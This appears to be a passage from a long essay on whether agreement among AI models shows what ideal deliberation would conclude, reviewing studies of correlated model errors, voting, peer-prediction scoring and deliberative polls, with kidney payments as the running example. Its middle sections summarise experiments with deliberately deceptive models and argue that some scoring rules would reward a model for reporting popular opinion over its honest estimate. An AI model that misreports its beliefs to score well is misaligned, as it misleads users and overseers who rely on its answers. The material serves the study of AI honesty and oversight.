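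Better models share more of their errors. Kim and colleagues found this even after allowing for company and architecture (the basic design of the model). Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found it in 130 models, comparing each one only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Their measure of similarity takes the agreement they observe and subtracts what two independent models of the same accuracy would show:

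similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

On yes-or-no questions, two independent models that are each 90% accurate agree 82% of the time by chance, so observed agreement of 82% gives a similarity of 0. If the models are each only 58% accurate, chance agreement is 51%, and the same 82% gives a similarity of 0.63. The measure would reveal the shared belief in the table, but calculating it requires the models' true accuracy, and nobody knows how accurate they are about what ideal deliberation would conclude.

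Goel and colleagues also had models grade other models' answers without an answer key. Graders gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One version of Alibaba's Qwen marked a smaller Qwen model's answers correct 71% of the time and a Llama model's 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). So if a second AI reviews the kidney estimate instead of producing its own, its approval may partly reflect its similarity to the first AI.

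Both 2025 studies predate today's leading models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had newer models judge which response was better in each of 400 pairs from a standard benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time. But their errors correlated at 0.56 on average, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

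Hossain and colleagues convert such correlations into an effective number of independent judges. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. A separate study, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), found that nine judges provided as much evidence as 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

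The effective number measures how much statistical information a panel carries. It doesn't predict how often the panel's majority is right or identify why its errors cluster. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that errors also cluster when some items are harder than others. Independent judges would then fail together on the hard ones.

The kidney figure is a number rather than a choice between options, so the closest evidence comes from tests of estimating quantities. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models answered Fermi questions, which ask for a rough estimate of an unfamiliar quantity. The models' average errors on each question correlated at 0.83 across models, or 0.60 to 0.69 by methods less sensitive to extreme values. If their biases had been independent, averaging the 15 models would have reduced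 the bias by a factor of about 3.9, but it did not reduce the bias at all (a factor of 1.00). Leading models may do better than these small ones, but greater size would not obviously correct a shared tendency to guess too high.

### Does polling several models help?

A majority vote can still be useful when errors are correlated, as long as they aren't identical. But in *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tried five ways of combining answers from five open models, with 25 answers from each, and no method consistently beat a single answer from one model. They used four sets of questions, covering common sense, general facts, expert knowledge and future events. On the questions about future events, no method did better than chance.

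On the yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, accuracy was 5.7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The result shows how Condorcet's theorem works in reverse when models are right less than half the time, so that more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. The sample was small, and the exam's makers selected questions that leading models had failed, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary questions. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also found that the models were better at predicting one another's answers than at identifying the truth, which is a reason for caution about any method that scores models on such predictions.

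They contrast these results with mathematics and programming, where taking many answers helps because a proof checker or test suite can identify the correct one, even if only one model in a hundred produces it. No such tool can identify the correct answer to the kidney question.

The benchmark results in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) are more favourable to voting than the paper suggests. The benchmark tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

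| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weakest model | 57.7% |
| Average of the 15 models | 74.6% |
| Majority vote of the 15 | 84.3% |
| Best single model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 90.5% |

Manrique and colleagues found that a vote among the models beat the average model by almost 10 points, and only three or four models beat the vote. They still conclude that voting doesn't help, because the models fail together. Someone who knows that Gemini is the best model should use it, but for ideal deliberation nobody can tell which model is best, so taking the vote would usually be better than picking one model. Part of the gap between the vote and the best model also comes from counting the weakest models' votes equally.

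Still, the vote was far less accurate than it would have been if the models had made errors independently. Fifteen independent models with an average accuracy of 74.6% would produce a correct majority about 98% of the time.

Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and infer that the group "knows" the answers. This inference is weak because, with four options per question, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time. The models together certainly know much more than random guessers, but this figure is not evidence of it.

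### What would make models more independent?

Using models from different companies does only a little to prevent shared errors. In Kim and colleagues' data, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 points more often than two from different companies on one leaderboard, and 2 points more often on the other. Hossain and colleagues found that errors correlated at 0.42 between leading models from different companies and at 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models. Using different architectures also helps only a little. Goel and colleagues studied models built on Mamba, an alternative to the usual design, and concluded that switching to it may not be enough to avoid shared errors.

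Hossain and colleagues found that errors were least correlated, at only 0.07, when they combined strong and weak models. The weak models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them.

| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
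| 6 leading models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| 6 leading and 5 open-weight models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The mixed panel provided the most independent information, but its majority was slightly less accurate than that of the three strongest models. Independence alone doesn't make a panel accurate, since adding models that make random mistakes also increases it. The aim is to find models that are accurate for different reasons.

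Different training data seems the most promising source of independence between models, although none of these studies tested it directly. Current models share gaps in their knowledge as well as facts. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models gave the same wrong answer to 172 of 3,000 yes-or-no questions about features of the world's writing systems, a pattern the title attributes to the legacy of empires. Models probably have similar gaps on the body, money and gifts, because the text that developers collect contains far more writing on these subjects from some societies than from others.

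Developers could train one model mainly on Islamic legal writing, another on Catholic moral theology and a third on secular bioethics, then ask each what ideal deliberators would conclude about paying kidney donors. If all three estimated that 70% would favour payment, the agreement would be harder to explain by a single inherited opinion. But each model might just report its own tradition's view, in which case the answers would be independent but wouldn't address the question. And if the developers then trained all three to satisfy the same kind of human raters, they could reintroduce the shared opinions that training on different texts had removed.

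Another approach is to compare estimates made by different methods. One AI could estimate the share directly. Another could run a discussion of the question among a thousand *persona agents*, which are language models told to answer as people with given profiles. A third could use only survey data on how people's views change as they learn more. These methods fail in different ways, as Campbell and Fiske's idea of validity requires, but the second and third would be much less independent if the same language model ran both.

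### Measuring dependence without the right answers

Nobody can calculate how often models share errors about ideal deliberation, but some parts of the dependence are measurable without knowing the right answers.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave their models 10,000 strings of random characters and made them choose A, B, C or D for each. There is no right answer, so two independent models should agree only by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, some pairs reached 0.35. The models must therefore share arbitrary tendencies as well as knowledge. The test can show that models are dependent, but a score near 0 would not show that they are independent on moral questions about kidneys, since a shared moral opinion would not affect their answers to random strings.

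Comparing how models respond to rewording gives a more relevant measure. Suppose we give two models 200 policies, each in two wordings that mean the same thing, and record how much each model's estimate changes between wordings. If the two models' changes correlate at 0.6, they share much of whatever makes them sensitive to wording. We can calculate this correlation without knowing the true share for any policy, but like any rewording test, it misses errors that are the same in every wording.

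A third measure needs four models. With three models, the formula for accuracy has three unknowns and three equations, so the data can rarely contradict it. With four there are six pairs and only four unknowns, and conditional independence predicts that

m₁₂ × m₃₄ = m₁₃ × m₂₄ = m₁₄ × m₂₃

because each product equals c₁ × c₂ × c₃ × c₄. Suppose every pair agrees 82% of the time except the first two models, which agree 92% of the time because one company made both. The first product is then 0.84 × 0.64, or about 0.54, while the others are about 0.41. The mismatch reveals that some models depend on one another more than the rest do. But if all four draw equally on one belief, every pair agrees 82% of the time, the three products are equal, and the data pass. So the test finds cliques within a group of models and misses a mistake common to the whole group, which is the case that matters most for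 ideal deliberation.

Researchers could also measure shared errors on related questions with known answers, such as how opinion on an issue changed after a public debate. However, the models that make the same errors on those questions may not be the ones that make the same errors about idealized deliberation.

### What disagreement shows

Disagreement between models is easier to interpret than agreement, because contradictory answers can't all be right, even if the models share training text and so tend to make the same mistakes. If 15 models split nine to six over whether a majority of ideal deliberators would favour payment, at least six of them are wrong.

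Shared errors make disagreement between models more informative. Models trained on the same text with similar methods are likely to give the same answer, so when they don't, their shared evidence probably doesn't settle the question. A user who sees estimates of 35%, 55%, 70% and 80% has good reason not to act on any of them.

When models disagree, the majority may well be wrong. On 27 of the 305 questions about Colombian law, three or fewer of the 15 models were correct. Some of those questions relied on a document that the models did not have, or on a court ruling more recent than their training data, so a model with better information would have been in a small minority. If four models estimate 70% support for kidney payments and a fifth estimates 45%, the average of 65% hides the fifth model's disagreement, which is the most interesting part of the result.

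It would be better to find out why the fifth model differs. It may have assumed a different kind of payment, in which case the models may not disagree. It may have relied on a recent study of donors' health, which people can check. Or all five may use the same facts and definition but differ in their estimates of how much weight deliberators would eventually give to exploitation. If models from different moral traditions keep disagreeing on that point, some of them may be mistaken, or ideal deliberation may have no single outcome.

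## Can models be scored by how well they predict one another?

A vote among AI models counts how many give each answer but ignores what each model expected the others to say, which can also be informative. Economists and psychologists have designed scoring methods that use such expectations. Participants earn points for predicting other participants' answers, or for giving answers that help a third party make those predictions. A tester can calculate the scores without knowing the right answer, and so could use these methods on estimates of what ideal deliberators would conclude.

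Simply rewarding agreement would be a bad idea. If a model earned points whenever its kidney figure matched the others', it would do best to report the most predictable figure, such as the result of the latest opinion poll, even if it estimated that deliberation would change people's minds. These methods are meant to give an honest answer the highest score.

### Answers that are more common than people expect

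Dražen Prelec of MIT proposed the *Bayesian truth serum* in 2004 for surveys about private opinions, where the surveyor can't tell whether a respondent is being truthful. Respondents give their own answer and predict what share of people will give each answer. The score for an answer is

log(share who gave it ÷ share that people predicted)

and respondents earn further points for accurate predictions. Suppose 30% of respondents say they would sell a kidney, and the average prediction was 20%. Everyone who gave that answer earns log(0.3 ÷ 0.2), or about 0.41. Those who said they wouldn't sell earn log(0.7 ÷ 0.8), or about −0.13.

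Honesty is the best strategy because people can reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. A woman who would sell a kidney knows of one such person, so she expects such people to be more common than other respondents do. She expects the crowd to underestimate how common her true answer is, which gives that answer the best expected score. The argument assumes that the other respondents are honest and that everyone has a *common prior*, meaning the same starting beliefs about how common each opinion might be.

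*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) used the same idea to find correct answers. Its rule picks the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted. Asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people wrongly said yes, probably because they knew it as a large and historic city. People who knew that the capital is Harrisburg said no, and expected to be outvoted. According to RetailWire, a trade publication, only about a third of a group of MIT students correctly said no, but this was more than the predicted 23%, so the rule picks "no".

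Prelec and colleagues explain the rule with two possible worlds. In one, Philadelphia is the capital and 90% of people say yes. In the other, it isn't, and 60% say yes. People know both percentages but not which world they live in, so their predictions fall between 60% and 90%. If the actual share is 60%, fewer people said yes than predicted, so the rule picks "no", even though most people say yes in both worlds. Confidence ratings can't replace the predictions. Prelec and colleagues constructed two questions with identical votes and confidence but opposite correct answers, so any rule that uses only votes and confidence must get one of them wrong.

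They tested the rule on 490 items, including state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' diagnoses of skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote overall, with 48% fewer on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge. *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games* found that the rule also beat majority votes, media experts and a statistical model at predicting American football results, though the paper describes its findings as exploratory.

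The art prices are the most encouraging case for ideal deliberation. An average professional had a 30% chance of recognising a $100,000 work as expensive, but a majority did so only 10% of the time. Each professional had separately allowed for the rarity of expensive works, so the vote counted the same shared knowledge many times. The surprisingly popular rule discounts the answers people expect others to give. If most AI models report current opinion on kidney payments and a few have a good reason to think that deliberation would overturn it, the rule might select the answer those few give.

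The rule might also pick out a minority with no such reason. Suppose we ask 100 people whether ideal deliberators would reject payment. Twenty belong to a faith that forbids selling any part of the body. They say yes and predict that 40% of people will agree. The other 80 say no and predict that 10% will say yes. The average prediction is 16% and the actual share is 20%, so "yes" is surprisingly popular. But the number of believers would be the same whatever ideal deliberators concluded. The rule requires an answer to be more common if it is true than if it is false, which holds for Harrisburg because people can look up the capital.

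Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that when the available evidence is misleading, the answer that best fits it may be wrong. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues give a more direct warning about language models, having found that surprise signals of this kind did not distinguish truth from consensus.

### Two teams that predict each other

Forecasting tournaments usually reward people for being close to what eventually happens, but nobody can observe the answer to a question such as how many lives a policy would have saved if a government had adopted it. For such questions, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed a substitute in *Reciprocal Scoring*. The organisers recruit forecasters with strong track records and divide them into two teams that can't communicate. Each forecaster predicts the median of the other team's forecasts, and closer predictions earn larger prizes. If the other team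 is trying hard to work out the truth, the best way to predict its forecast is to work out the truth too.

But teams could also match by being lazy. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all answer 0 without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these is an *equilibrium*, meaning nobody can gain by changing only their own answer. If Bob and Charlie both say 0, Anna wins nothing by modelling carefully and answering 500 million.

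Karger and colleagues rule out the lazy equilibria by assuming that at least one forecaster always does the serious work, the others know this, and the prize is worth the effort. They also assume that everyone expects careful work to lead to the same answer. Only the 500 million equilibrium then remains, because Bob can't match Anna without doing the modelling.

The last assumption is much harder to accept for kidney payments. Philosophers have argued about organ sales for decades without agreeing, so a forecaster who works hard has little reason to expect others who work hard to reach the same figure. The easiest figure for both teams to find is the result of today's opinion poll, which would be the equivalent of the 100 million that a quick search turns up.

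Karger and colleagues also give a more formal model, in which forecasters get more precise information by putting in more effort. Each forecaster's information is centred on the truth, and its errors are independent of everyone else's. Because of these assumptions, the average forecast approaches the truth as the prize grows. But a larger prize would not reduce a bias that all the forecasters share.

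### How reciprocal scoring performed

In their first study, Karger and colleagues randomly assigned 1,284 people recruited online to three groups. Each person forecast ten quantities for 30 June 2021, such as the oil price, the temperature in Sydney and COVID-19 cases in New York. One group competed for prizes for forecasts close to the actual outcomes, and another for forecasts close to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters, people who had performed in the top 2% of forecasting tournaments. The control group's prizes went to random winners. The table gives each group's median error on a scale where the control group's mean is 0 and lower figures are better.

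| Group | Error of middle forecast | Error of full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Control | -0.34 | -0.32 |
| Prize for matching the outcome | -0.53 | -0.61 |
| Prize for matching the panel | -0.52 | -0.51 |
| Superforecasters | -0.87 | -0.82 |

On the main measure, the people who aimed at the panel did as well as those who aimed at the outcome. The panel group did slightly but significantly worse on the second measure, which also covers how well people judged their own uncertainty. Both groups beat the control group on both measures.

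This is good evidence that rewarding people for predicting experts can replace rewarding them for predicting events. It is weaker evidence for the two-team design, because the participants were predicting a panel that had a known record and was competing to match the actual outcomes. Every question also came with historical data on the quantity being predicted, whereas there is no series of past ideal deliberations to extrapolate from.

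The second study did use two teams, each of about a dozen people with excellent forecasting records. Over two weeks in the summer of 2020, they forecast American COVID-19 deaths, first in general and then under each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams' rankings of the policies by lives saved correlated at 0.83.

The forecasters' general forecasts were much too low. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was about 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, but about 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The forecasters had given the year's total a 95% chance of staying below 300,000.

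An error in the general forecast might cancel out when forecasters compare policies, so their ranking could still be right. Karger and colleagues compared the ranking with later research, which broadly agreed that contact tracing and banning gatherings of more than 50 people did relatively little. But several studies found only weak evidence that stay-at-home orders worked, and the forecasters had ranked those as the most effective single policy. Karger and colleagues suggest that the studies may have examined looser orders than the one in the tournament.

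The prize was for predicting the other team's forecasts, and in an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, by about 15% on average. Seven explained that their own team's median was a good guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate. Four thought the other team might be biased.

### Helping a weaker model to predict

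Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted these ideas to language models. Their method gives models three roles. The *source* is the model under evaluation, the *target* is another model that answered the same question, and the *expert*, which can be much weaker than either, predicts the target's answer. The expert does this once without seeing the source's answer and once after seeing it. The source scores

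log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer)

Suppose the expert gives the target's actual answer a probability of 50% at first and 80% after reading the source's answer. The source scores log(0.8 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.47. If the source's answer had instead lowered the probability to 20%, the source would have scored about −0.92. Every model serves as both source and target, and the method adds up the scores over all pairs and experts.

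When all models are honest, the average score equals the *mutual information* between two models' answers, which measures how much knowing one answer helps predict the other. If the models agreed to say "70%" every time, they would score zero, because each answer would be predictable without seeing the other.

Qiu and colleagues state two theorems. The first assumes that all the models share a prior. Honest answering is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any model a higher expected score. The second lets the priors differ, but it requires that participants' and experts' priors be drawn independently from the same population, and it limits how far the priors diverge and how strongly one answer can predict another. If there are enough participants and experts, then with high probability a model can gain at most a small amount by lying while the others are honest. Neither theorem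 covers models that collude.

In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions on subjects from mathematics to law and used the answer key only to measure the results. They reduced the accuracy of a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. Then they trained it to prefer high-scoring answers over low-scoring ones. This second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. It worked better than training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter model that judged the answers directly.

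They also report that the same training hardly changed an undamaged model. So the scores helped the damaged model give answers it could already produce. There is no sign that they taught it anything new, and an AI that misjudges how deliberation would end needs new knowledge.

In the evaluation experiments, a model acting as judge did worse than random guessing at telling honest from deceptive answers when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size. The peer prediction scores still worked when the size gap was more than 100 times. Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. An ignorant juror depends much more on the witness than one who can solve the case alone, so a lie does more damage to the ignorant juror's predictions and is easier to detect.

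Detecting deception is different from detecting mistakes. The table shows how the scores correlated with whether individual answers were correct.

| Parameters of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | -0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | -0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | -0.16 | 0.24 |

With larger experts, peer prediction gave slightly higher scores to wrong answers. The correlations are low partly because an answer is either right or wrong while a score can take any value. When results were averaged over whole subjects, the overall correlation was 0.50. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing an expert by testing several on questions with known answers. This is sensible for exam questions, but a tester working on ideal deliberation would have no questions with known answers, and judging by the table,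 a poor choice of expert could reverse the ranking.

The correlation between average score and average accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models' priors differ less in scientific subjects. A question about whether payment exploits the poor has more in common with the humanities than with mathematics.

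The scores can also favour deceptive answers when enough participants are deceptive. In tests with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, this happened with two or three deceptive participants, but the scores favoured honest answers when there was only one. With a much smaller expert, the scores mostly still favoured honest answers, though results were mixed with three deceptive participants. All these models are weaker than today's leading ones.

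### Scoring a shared belief

The deceivers in that experiment were told to give false answers, but honest models that share a false belief can get the same result without intending to. In the earlier example of three models that draw on one shared belief, each is 58% accurate and any two agree 82% of the time.

Assume that yes and no are equally common and that the expert knows how often each pair of models agrees. Before seeing the source's answer, the expert gives each possible answer 50%. Afterwards it gives 82% to the target having said the same thing. The average score is

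0.82 × log(0.82 ÷ 0.5) + 0.18 × log(0.18 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 0.22

The independent models in that example, which are 90% accurate, agree just as often, so they earn exactly the same score.

If a model that always correctly predicts what ideal deliberators would conclude replaced one of the three, it would agree with each of the other two only 58% of the time.

| | Accuracy | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect model | 100% | 0.01 |
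| Each model with the shared belief | 58% | 0.12 |

The perfect model comes last by a wide margin. If it knows the popular belief, it can raise its score to about 0.12 by reporting that instead, even if the expert still interprets its answers the same way. The theorems don't rule this out, because they assume each model knows only its personal answer. A real AI would know both what people think about kidney payments now and what it expects them to think after deliberation, and the score would push it towards reporting what they think now.

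Qiu and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. Since their method accepts long written answers, the perfect model could write that most people would say one thing but that ideal deliberators would conclude another. That answer would help the expert predict the other models while telling the user the truth. But nearly all the points would come from the statement about most people, so the model would score almost as well if its claim about ideal deliberators were false.

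### Track records and large pools

Defenders of these methods rely partly on track records. Karger and colleagues argue that assuming other forecasters are biased is no longer a good way to win a tournament when the participants are known to be accurate and well calibrated. The equivalent for AI models would be to admit only those with excellent records on forecasts and opinion surveys. This would help exclude careless and dishonest models, but it would be much weaker evidence that the remaining ones are right about ideal deliberation. The forecasters in the COVID-19 tournament had excellent records on related questions but still underestimated the deaths.

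Large and diverse pools are the other defence. A forecaster who finds a relevant article in an obscure language might leave it out of her forecast if she thinks the other team hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues reply that if each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9 to the power 50, or about 0.5%. Diversity plays a similar role in Qiu and colleagues' second theorem, since a model gains little from a lie designed to fool particular models when the pool contains many different ones.

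The calculation is reasonable for people searching separately, but fifty language models that learned from much the same text are more likely to have all seen the article or all missed it. A pool can also have diverse priors while every member overestimates how far information changes people's moral views. The second theorem limits how much a model gains by misreporting its belief, but it doesn't show whether the belief is true.

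A stronger defence is that the realistic alternative may be no scoring at all. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) propose using these scores to supplement ordinary measures of accuracy on topics that resist objective scoring, and argue that even modest gains could be very valuable. In the first study, people with no incentive to be accurate did worse, which supports this view. Some of the benefit of incentives probably came from effort, as the control group spent less time on the survey, so an AI that already researches every question thoroughly would gain less. But a score that rewards honesty would directly address the worry that an AI knows how deliberators would probably divide and is reporting something else.

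Testers could also choose whom the AI has to predict. Karger and colleagues describe a tournament design by Scoblic and colleagues (2021), who identified four schools of thought on China and argued that the best forecasters could predict each school's forecasts. For kidney payments, a tester could ask the AI to predict how panels of Catholic theologians, utilitarian philosophers, transplant surgeons and people in debt would each judge the policy after studying the evidence. The tester could then check the predictions against the judgments of real panels. An AI that predicted all four well would understand the arguments people bring to the deliberation. The tester would still have to estimate how far the panels would persuade one another if they had unlimited time.

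## How well do AI estimates match real deliberative polls?

We can use a deliberative poll to compare an AI's forecast with real people's answers. If the AI can't predict what a representative sample would say about kidney payments after a weekend of study and discussion, we have little reason to trust its 70% figure. But we need to know how accurate the poll's result is before we judge an AI by it.

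### From the first interview to the last questionnaire

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polls to show what the public would think about an issue if it knew more and thought harder. *Considered Opinions* (Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, 2002) describes the first one, on crime, held in Manchester in April 1994.

| Stage | What happened in Manchester |
|---|---|
| Interview | Interviewers questioned 869 randomly selected British voters, a response rate of 74% |
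| Invitation | They invited all 869 to a weekend event, offering £50, a good hotel and a chance to appear on television; 301 people came |
| Briefing | Participants received a booklet with the main proposals and the arguments for and against them |
| Small groups | They spent five and a half hours in randomly assigned groups, led by trained moderators |
| Panels | They spent five hours questioning experts and politicians from the three main parties |
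| Questionnaire | At the end, they answered the same policy questions as in the interview |

Luskin and colleagues point out that many participants follow the news more closely and talk to family and friends about the topic once they have agreed to come, so the event starts to affect them before the weekend begins. The Manchester poll also had no randomly assigned control group, so events in the news could have caused some of the change. These are problems for studying why opinions changed, but they matter less for testing an AI's forecast, which only requires the final share.

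### How accurate is the poll itself?

A panel is a sample, so its result will differ by chance from what the whole country would have concluded after the same event. If n people take part and a share p of them favour a policy, the usual 95% margin is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

For 500 people who divide evenly, the 95% margin of sampling error is 4.4 points. So an AI that estimated exactly what the whole country would conclude would still miss the result of one such poll in twenty by more than 4.4 points. If organisers ran two such panels, the margin for the difference between their results would be √2 times as large, or 6.2 points.

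The formula assumes that participants' answers are independent, but people in the same discussion group hear the same arguments. We can account for this by applying the formula for the effective number of judges to each group. If groups have 15 members and the final answers within a group correlate at 0.05, the 500 participants provide as much information as about 294 independent people. The margin then rises to 5.7 points for one panel and to about 8 points for the gap between two.

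The margin also doesn't account for influences the whole panel shares. Everyone reads the same booklet and questions the same experts, and a second panel with a different booklet might reach a different result. *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, by Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, describes a benchmark that uses deliberative polls and acknowledges that it has to assume another random sample would not have changed its mind in a dramatically different way. The best way to test this assumption would be to run parallel panels on the same question, with booklets by different authors.

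Another source of error is that people choose whether to attend. *Deliberation and Referendum Voting* (Luskin, Fishkin and colleagues) analyses a deliberative poll from October 1999, two weeks before Australians voted on replacing the Queen with a president chosen by parliament. Of the 1,220 people interviewed, 347 attended the weekend of discussion. Beforehand, 57% of the participants favoured the change, compared with 51% of those who stayed home. The gap was not statistically significant, but it is larger than the sampling margin for a panel of 500.

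After the weekend, 73% of the participants favoured the change. The participants' average score on five questions about the proposal had risen from 39% to 70%, and support for a president elected by the public had fallen from 51.5% to 20.5%. Two weeks later the referendum failed, with 45% voting yes. An AI that had predicted 45% would have matched the referendum result but missed the deliberative poll's result by 28 points.

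It is hard to tell how much of such a change comes from learning. Most of the factual beliefs that changed in Australia moved in favour of a yes vote. The share who thought the flag would have to change fell from 59% to 8%. A sceptic could say that the yes side simply had better speakers that weekend. Sanders, in *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment*, studied a poll in which participants became more liberal on immigration and greener on climate change than a control group. He tested five explanations, including greater knowledge, a biased sample and pressure to conform in small groups.

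### Estimating informed opinion without a meeting

Political scientists were estimating what a well-informed public would think long before language models existed. They took an ordinary opinion survey that included a quiz on politics and used *regression*, a statistical technique that handles several characteristics at once, to estimate how people's opinions varied with their knowledge, income, age and so on. They then predicted what each respondent would think with a perfect quiz score and their other characteristics unchanged.

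A simplified example, with invented figures for kidney payments, uses only income and two levels of knowledge.

| | Support among the less informed | Support among the well informed | Share who are well informed | Support now | Support if everyone were well informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer half | 30% | 60% | 20% | 36% | 60% |
| Richer half | 50% | 70% | 60% | 62% | 70% |
| Everyone | | | 40% | 49% | 65% |

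In *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, Scott Althaus applied this approach to policy questions from the 1988 and 1992 American election surveys. He found that the public may appear more progressive on some issues, and more conservative on others, than it would if everyone were equally well informed.

The method's weakness is that it compares different people. Someone who knows a lot about kidney donation may have a relative on dialysis, and teaching other people the facts would not give them that experience. A regression can adjust for such differences only if the survey measured them. Luskin and colleagues make this point in favour of deliberative polls, which inform people and then measure the same people's opinions.

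*Knowledge and collective preferences* (Sturgis, 2003) compared the two methods on the same respondents. Both suggested that political awareness strongly affects individuals' opinions. Overall support mostly changed only modestly because people moved in opposite directions, but it shifted substantially on a significant minority of issues. Sturgis considered the two methods' estimates broadly similar and took this as some support for both.

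This is the kind of agreement that Campbell and Fiske wanted, because the methods can go wrong in different ways. Regression may attribute to knowledge effects that come from other traits of knowledgeable people, while a deliberative poll may reflect a persuasive speaker or a dominant group member. These faults are unlikely to produce the same result. However, both methods used the same respondents, so comparing them can't reveal a fault in the sample.

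Broad similarity is also easy to achieve when opinion changes little. If 50% favour a policy beforehand, regression might give 53% and the poll 47%. The two figures are only 6 points apart, but one shows information making the policy more popular and the other shows it making the policy less popular. Comparing the changes is a more demanding test. *A different take on the deliberative poll* (2005) looks beyond overall shares to whether deliberation alters the associations between people's answers to different questions. Two methods could agree on every share and still get these associations wrong.

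Regression on an existing survey is a useful baseline for judging an AI because it is simple and takes little effort. If the AI forecasts deliberative polls no better than the regression does, its apparent understanding of how people deliberate has not improved the forecast.

### Simulating the Shin-Kori panel

In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to finish two partly built nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested whether persona agents could reproduce the result. For each of six language models, the researchers built 498 agents using records from the poll's first survey, which the organizing committee had used to select the panel and had later published. Each agent had one respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The researchers chose respondents whose original opinions,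 sexes and ages matched the panel's.

The agents answered the survey, read a short summary of each side's case, and answered again. They then discussed the question in groups of six for three rounds and answered once more. The table shows the share who wanted to resume construction, among those who chose a side.

| | Before information | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% |
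| GPT-6-sol | 47.0% | 41.0% | 44.2% |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2% | 38.6% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7% | 34.0% | 30.6% |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4% | 34.7% | 36.9% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% |

All six models ended with a majority for stopping construction, while the real panel favoured resuming it. Sampling error can't explain the final gaps of 10 to 29 points, because none of the 95% intervals included zero even after Jang and colleagues allowed for chance variation among both the 471 panel members and the agents. After receiving information, the panel's support for resuming construction rose by about 2 points, but support fell in five of the six models.

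The models' estimates also became more similar as they became less accurate. Before the agents received any information, the estimates ranged from 29% to 89% and averaged 55%, 2 points below the panel's figure. After discussion they ranged from 31% to 49% and averaged 41%, 18 points too low. Someone who saw only the models would have had more reason to trust the final estimates, because all six now agreed on the verdict, even though all six were too low.

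Among panelists who had taken a side, the share favoring resuming hardly changed because the two sides grew at fairly similar rates. Support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57% of the whole panel, and support for stopping rose from about 28% to 39%, as the undecided fell from 35.8% to 3.3%. An AI could match the steady share without predicting that about a third of the panel would make up their minds.

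A forecast that deliberation would leave the resume share unchanged at 57.0% would have missed the final result by 2.2 points, a smaller error than any simulation's. An AI that reported current opinion as the outcome of deliberation would therefore have passed this test easily.

### Where the simulated opinions came from

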